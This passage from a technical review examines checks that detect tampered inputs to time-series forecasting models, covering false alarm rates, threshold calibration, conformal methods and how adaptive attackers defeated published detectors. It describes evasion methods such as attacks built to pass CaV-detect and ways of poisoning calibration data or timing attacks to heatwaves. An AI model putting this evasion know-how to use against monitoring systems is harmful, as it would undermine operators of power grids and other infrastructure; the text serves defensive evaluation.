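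A sudden real change can also make the forecasts disagree. If demand jumps at hour 480, only the even-hour subsample includes the jump at first, so its forecast may rise while the other stays where it was. Both subsamples include a high reading by hour 481, but with four subsamples, it takes until hour 483 for all of them to include one. A resulting false alarm would come just after the change, when the operator most needs a forecast.

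In two studies, forecasts relied heavily on the latest readings. Zhang and colleagues found that the readings closest to the forecast were consistently the most sensitive to attack. In *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) padded clean windows with extra values. Padding at the start barely changed TimesFM's squared error on traffic data, while padding at the end made it 24 times as large.

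### Other tests of forecast stability

Hua and colleagues altered clean inputs to generate varied forecasts and combine them into better ones. One of their alterations, missing data, resembles what ILID does when it drops readings. With data missing, TimesFM's squared error hardly changed on ETTh1, a companion to ETTh2, but rose by 46% on traffic data and 54% on electricity data. The error of Chronos, another foundation model, doubled on ETTh1. These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement, but they suggest that forecasts from subsamples will be much less reliable on some series than on others.

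Some foundation models also draw their forecasts at random, so they give a different forecast each time they receive the same window. In the experiments of Hua and colleagues, TimesFM gave the same result in every trial, while the error of a small version of a model called Moirai varied from trial to trial by as much as its average. With such a model, two forecasts can differ even if nobody has altered or split the window. The operator would have to average several forecasts for each subsample, which would take several times as much computation. Ma and colleagues did not test ILID on Chronos or Moirai.

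General-purpose language models may be even less steady. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) tested how much models' estimates of a patient's risk of a complication change when measurements are added or removed at the end of the record and the model stays the same. On a scale where lower is steadier, the language model Qwen3 scored 10.67 for one complication, high blood potassium, while the other models scored below 0.03. If a predictor's forecasts change that much when a clean record is lengthened or shortened, disagreement between them is weak evidence of tampering.

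Operators may be able to choose a steadier predictor. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (Klee and Xia, 2025) compared several models on retail sales and found that ensembles, which combine forecasts from multiple models, were more stable with little or no loss of accuracy. An ensemble might therefore allow a higher threshold at the same false rejection rate (FRR), though the study did not include attacks.

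### Which predictors can use it

ILID is model-agnostic, but it needs a predictor that accepts windows of different lengths and works on readings that are further apart than usual. Foundation models are built for this, but many other predictors are not. For example, the crowd-flow networks that CaV-detect protects take a fixed number of half-hourly states, so they could not process an input with half as many.

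An operator could interpolate the missing values in each subsample to restore the original length. That method would be closer to feature squeezing, and ILID's published error rates would not apply to it.

A task-specific model may be a poor fit for ILID even if it can run on inputs of several lengths. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the error of PatchTST, a network trained separately for each task, rose from 31.5% to 52% as the input window grew from 180 to 2,460 readings. On financial data, the error of a foundation model called TiRex was between 1.26% and 1.40% at both the shortest window (25 readings) and the longest (509). These tests changed the window's length but not the spacing of the readings, so they cover only half of what ILID requires.

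TimeLLM is a borderline case because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a tenth of each dataset, whereas TimeGPT and TimesFM made forecasts without fine-tuning. A model tuned on hourly readings may handle readings three hours apart less well, which could be one reason for TimeLLM's weak result on ETTh2.

Each installation needs its own threshold. In the main tests, the threshold ranged from 0.692 to 0.924, depending on the predictor, the data and the subsamples. If the provider of a commercial service replaces its model, the operator has to recalibrate the threshold but may not know that the model has changed.

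### The cost in queries

Each subsample requires a forecast of its own, in addition to the one the operator wants. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT, or about one cent per call. The table applies that price to series forecast once an hour for 30 days, assuming one series per call:

| | Calls per forecast | Calls per series per month | Cost per series per month | Series covered by 10,000 calls |
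|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 720 | $7 | 13 |
| Two subsamples | 3 | 2,160 | $21 | 4 |
| Four subsamples | 5 | 3,600 | $36 | 2 |

Calibration is cheap by comparison. With two subsamples for each of the 66 clean windows in the ETTh2 example, the 132 calls would cost about $1.30. Running the predictor locally avoids this charge but takes computing time. Two halves contain as many readings as the full window, so the check roughly doubles the computation rather than tripling it. The forecasts can also run in parallel, which limits the delay.

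Using more subsamples did not reliably improve detection. On the Romanian data with four subsamples, averaging all six pairs of forecasts missed 5 of 82 attacked windows, while using a single pair, which needs only two forecasts, missed one.

### Comparing a forecast with the next reading

A window's data can be false even when the forecasts from its subsamples agree. If an attacker multiplies every reading by 1.1, or replaces the last 20 days with 20 genuine days from the previous month, both subsamples come from the same false history, so their forecasts will probably agree.

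The check by Anand and colleagues, which compares each new reading with a TimesFM forecast, can catch an attacker who replays old readings. They tested it on a simulated weight on a spring, measured by three sensors. TimesFM forecast from the last 50 readings, and another 20 clean readings were enough to estimate the usual size of its errors. When the attacker replayed an earlier recording on all three sensors at once, the check raised sustained alarms starting 20 steps into the replay. A conventional detector with an exact model of the spring raised alarms for only three steps. The TimesFM check also raised fewer false alarms, with a false rejection rate (FRR) of 0.5%, compared with 2.8% for the conventional detector.

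In a simulated power grid with 34 measurements, the check raised alarms throughout the replay. It also flagged clean data more often than intended, which Anand and colleagues attribute to a calibration period of only 200 readings.

This check requires one forecast per sensor for each new reading. If the operator already uses TimesFM to forecast the same series every hour, the previous hour's forecast includes the expected value, so the comparison needs no extra query.

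## How many false alarms does a check raise?

A check can flag far more clean data than its operator chose to tolerate. Anand and colleagues saw this in their simulated power grid, as did Ma and colleagues with ILID. In one test they chose a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1.4% and observed 7.2%. Operators usually don't know what false-alarm rate a threshold will produce until the system is running, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). Some of the gap has simple statistical causes, which an operator can allow for in advance. The rest comes from changes in the data, such as heatwaves and ageing sensors, and is harder to predict.

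### Setting the threshold from clean scores

ILID scores each window by how similar the forecasts from its subsamples are, so low scores are suspicious. Ma and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold from the scores of some clean windows.

One way to set the threshold is to assume that the scores follow a normal distribution and estimate its mean and standard deviation. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the threshold is 0.913.

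The assumption is doubtful because similarity cannot exceed 1, so clean scores tend to bunch near the top and trail off below. If the shortfall from 1 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.03, the scores have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.90. But 3.6% of clean windows would fall below that threshold, not 1%.

The other way is to rank the clean scores and pick one of the lowest as the threshold, which requires no assumption about how they are distributed. The ILID tests used the second-lowest score. With 69 windows, Ma and colleagues counted this as an FRR of 1/69, or 1.4%.

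For new windows, the expected rate is about twice that. Sixty-nine ranked scores leave 70 gaps where a new score could fall, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest. If the new window resembles the old ones, each gap is equally likely. Two of the gaps are below the second-lowest score, so the expected FRR is 2/70, or 2.9%. Using the lowest score as the threshold would reduce it to 1.4%.

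The published results fit this explanation. The main ILID tests covered 15 combinations of predictor, dataset and subsample length. The chosen false-alarm rates average 1.1%, but the observed rates average 2.3%, close to the 2.2% predicted by counting gaps.

Even the corrected rate is only an average over many possible calibration sets. One operator has one set, which may contain unusually high or low scores by chance. If the threshold is the ℓ-th lowest of n clean scores, the true FRR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) confirmed this closely on separate calibration sets of 10,000 examples each. The distribution shows how much data an operator needs:

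| Clean windows | Threshold | Average FRR | Range covering 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Second-lowest score | 2.9% | 0.4–7.8% |
| 69 | Lowest score | 1.4% | 0.04–5.2% |
| 999 | 10th-lowest score | 1.0% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 9,999 | 100th-lowest score | 1.0% | 0.8–1.2% |

Long windows make large calibration sets hard to collect. If each window holds a week of hourly readings, 999 non-overlapping windows take 19 years to collect.

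### Error bars on small tests

The observed rate of 7.2% is uncertain because it comes from 5 false alarms in 69 clean windows. A 95% confidence interval for the true FRR is about 2% to 16%, so the result doesn't show that the data changed after calibration. Even if the data hadn't changed, a random split of the 138 windows would produce five or more false alarms about one time in ten.

The same caution applies to false acceptance rates (FAR). In one TimeGPT test, ILID caught all 66 attacked windows. A check with a true FAR of 4.4% would have a 5% chance of doing that, so the test can't rule out a FAR of about 4%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the FAR after n attacks without a miss is 3/n, so showing that the FAR is below 1% takes about 300 attacked windows with no misses.

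These intervals are too narrow because the windows are not independent. The ETTh2 dataset covers two years, or about 17,500 hours, but 138 windows of 168 hours add up to 23,184 hours, so many of the windows must overlap. The five false alarms could all come from one unusual week.

Small counts also blur the choice between false alarms and missed attacks. Ma and colleagues tried three thresholds with TimesFM on ETTh2:

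| Chosen FRR | Threshold | Observed FRR | Observed FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.834 | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 0.851 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 3% | 0.885 | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 103 clean and 103 attacked windows, so moving from the first threshold to the last added four false alarms and caught six more attacks. That looks like a good trade-off in this test, where half the windows are attacked, but attacks are likely to be far rarer in real use.

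### When attacks are rare

A system that forecasts every half hour makes 17,520 forecasts a year. With an FRR of 0.5%, the most that Ali and colleagues allowed for CaV-detect, the check raises about 88 false alarms a year. If an attacker alters 10 windows in that year and the check catches all of them, about one alarm in ten is real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of windows that are attacked,

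share of alarms that are real = π(1 − FAR) / [π(1 − FAR) + (1 − π) × FRR]

With 10 attacked windows a year and a FAR of zero, the formula gives:

| FRR | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 876 | 1% |
| 1% | 175 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 85% |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that caught every break-in would need an FRR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FRR of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. The detection rate has much less effect, since at an FRR of 1 in 100,000, catching 70% of break-ins instead of all of them would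 reduce the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. To keep the share of false alarms below half, the half-hourly forecaster's check would need an FRR below 0.06%. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

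The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many series the operator covers. A check that raises 88 false alarms a year on one series averages less than two a week, and a person could look into every alarm. A utility that forecasts demand at 500 substations would get 120 false alarms a day from the same check.

### Why false alarms come in runs

Over a year, false alarms come in clusters. One odd record can set off CaV-detect six times in a row, so 88 false alarms may come from about 15 separate problems. With hourly forecasts, a faulty reading stays in ILID's 480-reading window for 20 days, although its effect probably fades as it ages.

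Clean data are also more unusual at some times than at others. Suppose a check on half-hourly electricity demand flags 0.2% of clean windows on ordinary days and 10% on 12 days of heatwaves and public holidays. Its average FRR over the year is about 0.5%, but it raises 34 false alarms on the 353 ordinary days and 58 on the other 12, or about five on each of the 12. During a heatwave, demand may be close to what the grid can supply, so false alarms reduce the operator's confidence in the forecast when an error would do the most harm.

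An attacker could take advantage of this by tampering with the inputs during a heatwave. Axelsson repeats an old observation that an intruder does best to tackle a burglar alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

Whether an alarm caused by a sensor fault is false depends on the definition. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) tested two detectors on a small working water-treatment plant while invited teams attacked it. The detectors looked for violations of physical relations that should always hold. The researchers had seen no false alarms in normal operation, but they did not count an alarm as false just because a natural fault caused it, since the detectors cannot tell a fault from an attack. Under the definition of FRR used for CaV-detect and ILID, such an alarm would be false because nobody tampered with the data. It may still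 be useful to an operator, because a broken sensor can also spoil a forecast.

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, measured how much such faults worsen forecasts. They trained nine kinds of forecasting network on six sets of industrial data, including data from a water-treatment testbed. They then simulated ten disturbances, each affecting a tenth of the sensors. These included drifting, noisy and frozen sensors, missing data and outliers. A network scored near 1 if the disturbances barely changed its error and near 0 if they greatly increased it.

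The best network, an LSTM, had an average robustness score of 0.64. A simple model called DLinear had the lowest error on clean data but also the lowest robustness score, 0.28. Missing data harmed the forecasts most overall, although removing more data sometimes improved them.

Windmann and colleagues tested forecasters, not input checks, so their scores don't include a false rejection rate. The results still matter for checks that rely on forecasts, such as ILID and the TimesFM residual test, because a frozen sensor that sharply changes the forecasts may also change the score the check computes from them. DLinear's result suggests that an operator shouldn't choose a forecaster for such a check by its accuracy on clean data alone. Researchers could use the same simulated faults to measure how often a check flags each kind, but the ILID tests did not include any.

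Slow drift can raise the false rejection rate (FRR) even when no single reading looks wrong. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the lowest 1% of them. If the average score then falls by half a standard deviation, the FRR rises to 3.4%, and if it falls by a full standard deviation, the FRR rises to 9.2%.

### Updating the threshold

An operator can respond to drift by recalibrating as new data arrive. Ma and colleagues tried this with ILID. Whenever the check accepted a window, they added its score to the calibration set and dropped the oldest score.

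They report that updating the threshold improved detection significantly, but the differences were small. The updated threshold caught one more attack out of 66 on ETTh2, one more out of 82 on the Romanian data and about three more out of 103 on the Northern Illinois data, where it also raised two more false alarms.

A side effect of the update may explain this pattern. Only accepted windows enter the calibration set, so every new score is at or above the current threshold. If the operator always sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, it can rise when an old low score drops out but can never fall, so the check becomes stricter over time. If similarity falls for a natural reason, such as a new factory with an irregular load, the threshold cannot drop to match and the false alarms continue.

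Fitting a normal distribution avoids this problem, but an attacker who kept producing windows just above the threshold could gradually lower it. Suppose 66 clean scores have a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the threshold for an FRR of 1% is 0.913. If five windows with a similarity of 0.915 replace five typical ones, the mean falls, the standard deviation grows and the threshold drops to about 0.904. Axelsson listed this as a weakness of anomaly detection in general, since an attacker may train the system to treat an attack as normal.

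Attacked data in the calibration set can push the FRR below or above the chosen rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers usually lower the FRR, because their suspicious scores make later suspicious scores look normal. The check then detects fewer attacks. But if the outliers look less suspicious than ordinary data, the FRR can rise. An attacker could lower the FRR to hide an attack or raise it to flood the operator with false alarms.

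One precaution is to keep the original calibration set and require a person's approval before the threshold moves outside a fixed range. This limits what the attacker can gain but slows the response to real changes.

### Conformal calibration

The corrected ranking rule is a simple case of conformal calibration, which works with any score. For each new window, the operator calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of clean windows at least as suspicious as the new one) / (n + 1)

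The check flags the window if its p-value is at most the chosen FRR. With 69 clean windows, a window more suspicious than all of them has a p-value of 1/70, or 1.4%. If the operator sets the FRR below that, the check never flags anything, so a lower rate requires more clean windows.

The average FRR is guaranteed to be no higher than the chosen rate if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the clean scores and the new one is equally likely. Seasons and drift break this condition because they make a score from July more likely to resemble the previous day's score than one from January.

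Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, deal with this by giving each past score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Their scores are the errors of a foundation model's forecasts. If W is the sum of the weights and α the chosen rate, the guarantee becomes

FRR ≤ α + sum of wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if the new score and the i-th past score swapped places, and it is zero for exchangeable data. Giving low weights to past scores from different conditions reduces the extra term. In an example with a repeating signal, the method learned to give more weight to errors from similar parts of the cycle.

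The formula shows how drift can affect the false alarm rate, but the operator can't calculate the size of the effect without knowing dᵢ. Low weights also raise the smallest false alarm rate that the operator can set, which is about 1/(W + 1). If each score counts 1% less than the next newer one, W cannot exceed 100 and the minimum is about 1%. A minimum of 0.1% requires weights that add up to about 1,000, which means relying on much older scores from conditions that may no longer apply.

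Even with exchangeable data, the standard guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter version. The operator chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and adjusts the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least that share of calibration sets. With this adjustment, the check may miss more real outliers.

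Bates and colleagues also address the base-rate problem. Instead of the FRR, an operator can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged windows that are clean. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of a batch of m windows from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the windows with the k lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, for conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate within the limit on average if the windows are independent.

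The procedure needs a large calibration set, however. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 similar series at once and wants no more than 10% of the flags to be false. With 69 clean windows in the calibration set, the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, so the procedure can't flag any series unless at least 143 of them reach that value. With 9,999 clean windows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/10,000, and the procedure can flag a single series that reaches it.

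### Adding up evidence over time

An operator can also wait for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies in computer security as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to add up weak evidence. Let z be how suspicious a window looks compared with the clean average, in standard deviations. After each window, the operator updates a running total:

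S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

The operator raises an alarm when S exceeds 5, then resets S to zero. Subtracting 0.5 at each window keeps S near zero on clean data. If every window is 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than average, S grows by 1 per window and the alarm comes at the sixth.

The table compares CUSUM with a test that checks each window separately and flags it if z exceeds 3.07. The figures come from a standard approximation that assumes the scores are independent and normally distributed.

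| | Separate windows | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average windows between false alarms | 938 | 938 |
| Average windows needed to detect a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation | 52 | 10 |
| Chance of catching a single window raised by 4 standard deviations | 82% | 7%, starting from S = 0 |

On half-hourly data, both tests would raise about 19 false alarms a year. CUSUM would detect the lasting attack after about five hours instead of 26, but the forecaster would have used about ten attacked windows by then. CUSUM is a poor defence against brief attacks. An attack like INTARG, which alters fewer than a tenth of time steps, might never produce a large total, because the clean windows in between would reduce it.

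CUSUM is also sensitive to small calibration errors, because it adds them up along with the evidence. An average estimated from 69 clean scores is typically wrong by about 0.12 standard deviations. An error of that size in the wrong direction would shorten the time between false alarms from 938 windows to about 360. Overlapping windows can shorten it further, because one odd reading pushes several successive scores in the same direction.

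Bates and colleagues found a similar problem with Fisher's test, which combines the p-values of many observations into one result. If all the p-values come from the same calibration set, an unlucky set affects all of them. In large samples with three times as many new observations as calibration ones, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. With 69 clean windows and half-hourly forecasts, the operator would reach that ratio in a little over four days. They show that adjusting the test's critical value corrects the error.

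### Combining several checks

An operator with two checks can flag a window that fails either one, or only a window that fails both. Suppose each has an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 20%, and their errors are independent. With 10 attacked windows among a year's half-hourly forecasts, the results are:

| Rule | FRR | FAR | False alarms a year | Attacked windows caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
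| One check | 1% | 20% | 175 | 8 | 4% |
| Flag if either fails | 1.99% | 4% | 348 | 9.6 | 3% |
| Flag only if both fail | 0.01% | 36% | 2 | 6.4 | 79% |

CaV-detect flags a window that fails either of its two tests. The benefit of combining them depends on what each test can still catch. Ali and colleagues found that when an attack satisfied the consistency test, the overall FAR was the same as that of the validity test.

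False alarms accumulate as the operator adds more checks. Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of clean windows would together flag 9.6% of them. The operator can keep the total at or below 1% by setting each check to flag only 0.1%. This works even if the checks' errors are related, but each check will then miss more attacks.

Raising an alarm only when both checks fail gives a much lower FRR in the table, 0.01%, but that figure assumes the two checks' false alarms are independent. A heatwave or a faulty sensor can make a clean window fail both checks. If half of each check's false alarms fall on the same windows, the combined FRR is 0.5%, and the operator is back to 88 false alarms a year.

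## What happens when the attacker knows the check?

Most of the detection rates published for forecasting checks come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the check. An operator can't assume that real attacks will be the same. CaV-detect and ILID are published methods and TimesFM is a public model, so an attacker could build a copy of the defence and test perturbations in private. A check should therefore be judged by its false acceptance rate (FAR) against an adaptive attacker.

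### Detectors that failed on images and speech

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors for image classifiers, all proposed within about a year. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about them. Six did much worse than their designers had claimed even against an attacker who was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of the stronger ones, and at that setting it also flagged 28% of untampered pictures.

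Their results for one of the ten show how little a high detection rate can mean. This detector was a network trained to put tampered pictures of handwritten digits into a class of their own:

| What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | The detector caught 98.5% of attacks |
| The detector and all its parameters | Every attack succeeded, with changes 10% larger than an undefended network required |
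| How the detector was trained, but not its parameters | 98% of attacks succeeded, with changes 4% larger than without the detector |

Another detector worked only because of a quirk in the data. The digits sit in the middle of each picture, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and standard attacks changed them slightly. On colour photographs, which have no such border, the detector found no difference between tampered and untampered pictures. Forecasting data have quirks too, such as solar output being zero at night, so a detector could score well just by flagging attacks that added a little power at 2 a.m.

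Carlini and Wagner did not always defeat a detector on their first attempt. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flagged a picture if the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered by the first attack designed to evade it. They traced the failure to a numerical problem in the attack, changed the attack and then defeated the detector.

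Researchers responded by testing defences against adaptive attackers more often. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no published defence included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. Most of the thirteen added no protection. In many cases the designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

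Twelve of the thirteen defenses protected image classifiers. The other protected speech recognition and is the most similar to ILID. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately, compared the result with the start of the full recording's transcript, and flagged the recording if the two differed too much. Its most demanding version cut the recording at a random point.

The designers had tried three adaptive attacks, and attacks on some recordings failed even when the attacker could change the sound without limit. Tramèr and colleagues recognised this as a sign of a faulty test, because an attacker with no limit should eventually succeed. Their own attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, no matter where the recording was cut. The median size of the change rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

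*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that adaptive testing was becoming standard practice. It also describes an attack on defences mathematically guaranteed to withstand changes up to a certain size. The attack used larger changes that were still hard to see. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says this stricter standard has greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gain attention. It names adversarial training as one of the few defences that keep any advantage.

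### CaV-detect against an informed attacker

CaV-detect's FAR of 0% was measured against attackers who didn't know about it. Ali and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of both of its tests. In their first attempt, they penalized the attack for failing either test, and it could no longer change the forecast considerably. They attributed this to the strictness of the tests, which they said pulled the search for a perturbation in conflicting directions. They published no figures for this attempt.

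If Ali and colleagues had stopped there, CaV-detect would have appeared to withstand an informed white-box attacker. But they multiplied the two scores by ten billion, which made the penalty for inconsistency far outweigh the attack's goal. A mismatch of one device counts as 0.001 after scaling, so it added ten million to the penalty. The distance between the forecast and the attacker's target could hardly exceed 2,048, one unit for each number in the forecast. Moving the forecast closer to the target could therefore hardly make up for even the slightest inconsistency.

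Ali and colleagues next reformulated the attack so that it satisfied the consistency test from the start. They kept the same huge penalty for the validity test, but that test has some slack, so the attack could change the forecast without incurring the penalty. They also built a new attack, CVPR (consistent, valid and physically realizable), which has the rules of both tests built in and needs no penalty.

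| Attack | FAR of the consistency test | FAR of CaV-detect as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks, unaware of the check | 0% | 0% |
| Standard attacks with a penalty | Not published | Not published |
| Standard attacks, reformulated | 100% | Roughly 80–100% in most settings |
| CVPR | 100% | Over 99.7% |

CaV-detect's false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean windows it flags, was at most 0.5% throughout. It flagged fewer than 0.3% of the windows attacked with CVPR, which is about the same rate, so an alarm gives the operator no evidence of an attack.

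A check with a FAR of 80% may still catch an attack that continues for hours. If the results for successive windows were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten windows would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real chance is probably lower. Against CVPR, the same calculation gives at most 3%.

No threshold for the validity test would stop CVPR without also flagging clean data. If the real counts and the invented counts each satisfy the test's rules, their totals do too. Residual tests in power grids have a similar weakness.

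The exception was FGSM, the attack that takes a single step. With the largest budget, 100 devices per count, its FAR fell to 0% on two of the three forecasters. Ali and colleagues explain that a gradient computed once is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. The drop therefore reflects a weakness in the attack and doesn't show that the check is strong. An attacker who may change each count by up to 100 devices could still change it by only 10, so a larger budget can't make a competent attacker easier to catch.

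The 100% for the consistency test also seems to apply to attacks that are already under way. The reformulated attacks apply the same perturbation to all six states in a window. If an attacker starts at noon by altering the whole window, that window fails the test, because five of its states also appear, unaltered, in the window the operator stored at 11:30. An attacker who falsifies counts only as they arrive causes no mismatch, but the first five forecasts still use some genuine states, so the perturbation isn't the one that Ali and colleagues tested. They do not report how often an attack gets through this opening stage or what it achieves there.

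Testing only attackers unaware of CaV-detect would also have given a misleading comparison of the forecasters. The STResnet was the easiest to attack in those tests, so an operator could have ruled it out. Against adaptive attacks, however, it did as well as the MLP or better, and the TGCN was the most robust.

### What the ILID tests show

Ma and colleagues claim that ILID resists adaptive attackers because its settings are random. The operator can choose how long the subsamples are, how to draw them from the window and which pairs of forecasts to compare. An attacker can't control these choices and may not know them.

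They support the claim with three experiments. In the first, they used TimesFM and the Northern Illinois data, and varied the length of the subsamples. Subsamples of 153, 128, 85 and 64 readings gave FARs between 1.0% and 6.8%, and FRRs between 1.0% and 5.8%. In the second, they used TimeGPT and the Romanian data, and varied how many pairwise scores the check averaged. The FAR stayed between 0% and 6.1%.

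These experiments show that ILID works with many different settings, but not that it resists an informed attacker, because the attacks would have produced the same perturbations whatever settings the operator chose.

The third experiment comes closer. Ma and colleagues reasoned that ILID works because attacks spread their changes over the whole window, so they tried an attack that altered only 40% of the time steps. It raised the average error from 0.257 to 0.403, compared with 0.425 for the ordinary attack. ILID detected it slightly better, with a FAR of 1.0% instead of 1.9%, or one miss instead of two among about 103 attacked windows. Ma and colleagues suggest that concentrating the attack required larger changes to each altered reading, so removing some of those readings disturbed the forecasts more.

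Tramèr and colleagues would treat this result as a warning. They argue that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence, and that if it doesn't, the attack probably doesn't suit the defence. Altering fewer time steps is a guess about what might defeat ILID. ILID classifies an input by how closely forecasts agree, and Ma and colleagues tested no attack designed to keep that agreement high while changing the forecast.

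Such an attack isn't certain to succeed, because it would have to control several forecasts at once within the same budget. Against a commercial service such as TimeGPT, each trial would also take three to five queries instead of one if the attacker needed every forecast the operator uses. But scaling the forecasts up by different amounts would not lower their Pearson similarity. The speech detector also relied on agreement between parts of an input, and it made attacks only slightly harder. ILID's FAR against an attacker who targets its score is unknown.

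### Secret settings, randomness and several checks

An operator makes ILID's random choices once and then keeps them fixed, which Ma and colleagues compare to setting a random seed. The choices therefore work like a secret configuration. Four subsamples give six pairwise scores, and Ma and colleagues count 63 ways to choose which of those scores to average. They argue that this leaves the attacker with considerable uncertainty.

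The attack is less difficult than the number of combinations suggests. All 63 averages come from the same six scores, so if all six are high enough, the window passes whichever scores the operator chose to average. Drawing readings at random gives far more possibilities, but they resemble each other. Two random subsamples that each contain 60% of a window have, on average, 60% of their readings in common. Tramèr and colleagues prepared their attack on the speech detector for only three cut points, but it also worked for the cut points in between.

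Other evidence suggests that keeping the detector's data secret doesn't help much either. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated judged each picture by its resemblance to known clean ones. They gave the attacker a separate sample of clean pictures, about a twentieth of the total, and kept the detector's own sample secret. The attack still succeeded, and it changed the pictures no more than when the attacker knew the detector fully. An operator who keeps calibration data private may gain just as little if an attacker can obtain similar data elsewhere.

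Keeping the check secret can still be useful in forecasting, because an attacker who guesses wrong may set off an alarm and lose access to the sensor. Someone attacking a copy of an image classifier can retry at no risk. But secrecy only helps in this way if the operator investigates alarms, and it helps CaV-detect little because its rules and zero thresholds are public.

An operator could instead make a new random choice for every window. Suppose a perturbation passes 90% of the possible choices. If the operator keeps one choice, the attacker has about a 90% chance of passing, and may then pass every time. If the operator draws a new choice for each forecast, the chance of passing ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the operator would need a calibrated threshold for every possible choice, and clean windows would also face a new draw each time.

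The record of such defences is poor. ME-Net, one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied, randomly discarded many of a picture's pixels and reconstructed the picture from the rest. In a test like the designers' own, it classified 35% of pictures correctly under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the randomness, this fell to 15%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%, so the random step had made the model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't rely on it in a principled way.

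A third reply is to run several checks together. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Its designers had reported 13.5% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 1.5% using less than a third of the budget, and concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak". Combining detectors can also produce many false alarms. Carlini and Wagner examined a combined detector that accepted a picture only if every stage accepted it. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 37% of untampered digits, and the whole series flagged 92%.

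Those three networks all received the same picture, and the attacker could change every pixel of it. Forecasting checks can use data that the attacker doesn't control. A compromised thermometer's readings differ from those of nearby thermometers even if the attacker knows how the operator compares them, unless the attacker can alter the nearby readings too. CaV-detect's two tests are very different, but it lacks this advantage when an attacker can edit the whole window.

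### What a convincing evaluation includes

An attack that ignores the check is still worth running first, because a check that fails against it will also fail against a better-informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating this as a sanity check and putting the results in an appendix. Most of the evaluation should consist of attacks designed to get past the particular check by someone who has studied how it works. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that beat all thirteen defences, and they argue that designing attacks for a particular defence can't be automated. An attack designed for CaV-detect is therefore a poor test of ILID.

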